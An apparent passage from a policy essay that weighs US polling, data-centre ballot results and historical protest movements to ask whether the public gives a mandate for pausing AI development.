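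Americans do want the government involved in AI safety more generally. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. For the most capable models, 65% preferred required government review and 22% preferred voluntary review. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%. None of these questions covered inspectors from other countries, which a joint pause would probably need.

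### How much AI matters to people

Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In July 2026, less than 0.5% of the 1,200 adults it interviewed mentioned the advancement of computers or technology, the closest category to AI in Gallup (2026), while 28% mentioned the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists technology at 1% in August and September, and no higher in any earlier month that year. Gallup may have recorded some worries about AI under other headings, such as jobs, but only 1% named unemployment in July.

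Questions that list issues produce much higher figures. In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults about issues in the midterm elections, and 35% counted AI among the most important to their vote, according to EconoTimes, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These five figures add up to 337%, so people chose more than three issues each on average and could choose AI without leaving out the economy. In Gallup's 1959 polls, similarly few people named nuclear testing unprompted, while closed questions from the 1950s suggested that about a third of the public took a strong interest in it.

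Most people worried little about AI day to day when the idea of a pause first became widely known. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in everyday life. Only 4% thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Concern about AI has since grown among some groups, but Gallup's open question shows it is still not a leading national worry.

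Senior congressional staff do not see AI as a major concern for voters either. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living came first at 93%, while AI and data centres together got 6%, with almost no difference between the parties. Staff may be wrong about voters, but their beliefs matter because they advise the people who would have to vote for a pause. In an AI Policy Institute poll of the public, 74% said AI will become a more important political issue than it is now.

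Even a strong opinion on AI will change few votes when the parties look so similar on the issue that it is hard to choose between them. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said about the same, the highest share for any of the eight.

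### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures proposing various restrictions on building data centres, the physical infrastructure for AI. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

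These votes had consequences that answers to a pollster don't, and some towns gave up construction work and tax revenue. The votes are therefore good evidence that opposition to data centres is real, but much weaker evidence of support for pausing AI. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which a company could reduce with better engineering or move elsewhere by building in another county. A voter could use a chatbot every day and want AI to advance quickly, but still not want a data centre nearby. A pause on training the most powerful models also would not necessarily stop anyone from building data centres to run existing models.

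The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. They held ballots because someone had proposed a data centre, or people feared one, and opponents had organised against it. The people who sent in forms during Britain's debate on GM crops were similarly self-selected.

National polls avoid that problem and also show opposition, though not on the scale of the ballots. In Annenberg's survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In September, Quinnipiac found 72% against an AI data centre in their community and 21% in favour. The two opposition figures aren't directly comparable, because Quinnipiac's figures leave only 7% who took no side. Among people who took a side, opposition was 70% in the first poll and 77% in the second.

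The AI Policy Institute's survey gives a better idea of how much of this opposition is about AI itself. When people had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules for AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with help for displaced workers, 38% chose the identically worded ban and 47% chose the regulated data centre. This 19-point fall in support for the ban suggests that some of the opposition does concern AI. But when the alternative was regulation, the ban on data centres had more support than the ban on powerful AI (38% compared with 21%), most likely because the rules on offer did nothing about electricity or water.

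The institute writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. These figures match only the question that offered a choice between a data centre with guardrails and one without, so people could not refuse both. When they could refuse, fewer than half of voters accepted the data centre.

### A mandate or easy agreement?

Campaigners argue that the public has already decided and that governments are ignoring it. Public Citizen, for instance, says its compilation of polls shows overwhelming support for a crackdown. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an analysis of a 2023 survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience, concludes that people working on AI safety can expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals for risk mitigation", because the public is more likely to accept policies that match its concerns. *Are we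 Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, counts the polls among several signs that there is more room for cooperation, but cautions that public concern does not necessarily change policy.

The case for a mandate is strongest on regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Those who said too little included 53% of Republicans and even 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country. Voters preferred required review of powerful models to voluntary review by almost three to one, but the main federal arrangement so far is a voluntary accord. Campaigners can fairly say that policy on regulation does not match public opinion.

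There is less evidence of a mandate for a pause. Most people support one when a pollster proposes it on its own, and that majority is real. But most voters would get their first choice if governments introduced strict, compulsory safety standards. Campaigners could reply that standards able to keep AI under control don't yet exist, so a pause is the only honest way to provide what voters want. Polls can't settle that argument because it is about the technology.

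Sceptics doubt that support for a pause means much, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing, few people have thought about the subject, and a determined opposition could change their minds. Rethink Priorities, whose own poll found a majority for a pause, warns that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people form on the spot and do not really hold. It also doubts that positions well beyond the public's present level of concern would appeal to many people.

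Low salience is the sceptics' best evidence, since an issue that 1% of people name unprompted is unlikely to decide many votes. They have less evidence for their prediction that support would collapse. Brief counter-arguments barely moved opinion in 2023. To bring support in Verasight's 2025 poll below 50%, opponents would have to win over more than half of those who only somewhat favoured a pause. That is possible, but would take a much larger effect than any counter-argument to a pause has yet produced in a poll.

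The sceptics may still prove right if the parties take opposite sides. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI, unlike many earlier technological upheavals, had not become a strongly polarising issue. Supporters of different parties agree in today's polls partly because the parties have not fought over the issue. If Zaller's account of public opinion is correct, that agreement would weaken once trusted politicians began disagreeing about a pause, even if a sentence in a questionnaire does little to change it.

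### Lessons from earlier protests

Other writers think the size of the majority matters less than whether people organise. Charlie Harrison wrote two essays on this in 2023, during a research project with the Existential Risk Alliance. The first, *Go Mobilize*, draws lessons for pausing AI from the protests against GM crops. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of those protests and surveyed six expert historians, but spent only another 10 hours on social movements in general, so is less confident about the lessons for AI. Harrison also discloses taking part in several AI protests.

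The second essay, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), responds to the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who has argued that new technologies spread by default. It estimates how much protest changed the outcome in six cases where people opposed a technology. A range of 5 to 15 means that protest made the outcome between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely. The estimates are rough because Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case, and he invited experts to point out mistakes. Six selected cases also cannot show how often protest fails.

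One reader replying to *Efficacy of AI Activism* argued that a protest's success depends on the political setting, and that it was unsurprising that the government listened to protesters in a well-functioning democracy such as Sweden. Another reader supported several of the technologies in question and thought the protesters had been wrong about them, but believed that campaigners could still learn from the protesters' tactics.

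The political setting also mattered for GM crops. Companies needed official approval to sell a new crop in Europe, so protesters only had to persuade enough governments to withhold it. AI companies do not need permission to train a model, so a movement for a pause would have to persuade governments to act, which is usually harder.

Even if a pause is popular, campaigners might slow AI more effectively by demanding reasonable conditions than by demanding a halt. Clare (2023) makes this argument in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, using an analogy with people who block new housing. They rarely say they oppose housing, and instead ask for it to be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which few people can object to. Rethink Priorities' results are consistent with this argument, since 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 51% wanted a pause, but the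 gap is modest and both proposals had far more supporters than opponents. The AI Policy Institute's comparison of standards with a ban supports Clare more strongly. The data-centre ballots are a partial exception, because voters were willing to back open restrictions on building.

Opponents of data centres are obvious potential allies for a pause campaign, but the alliance could change what the campaign is about. When a reader asked about a similar alliance with groups such as artists who are suing AI companies, Harrison thought that informal cooperation would not weaken a message about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but that becoming a general protest movement against AI would. A broader message might reach more people, but many of the new supporters would have joined because of their electricity bills, and a company could satisfy them by paying for its own power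 while continuing to train larger models.
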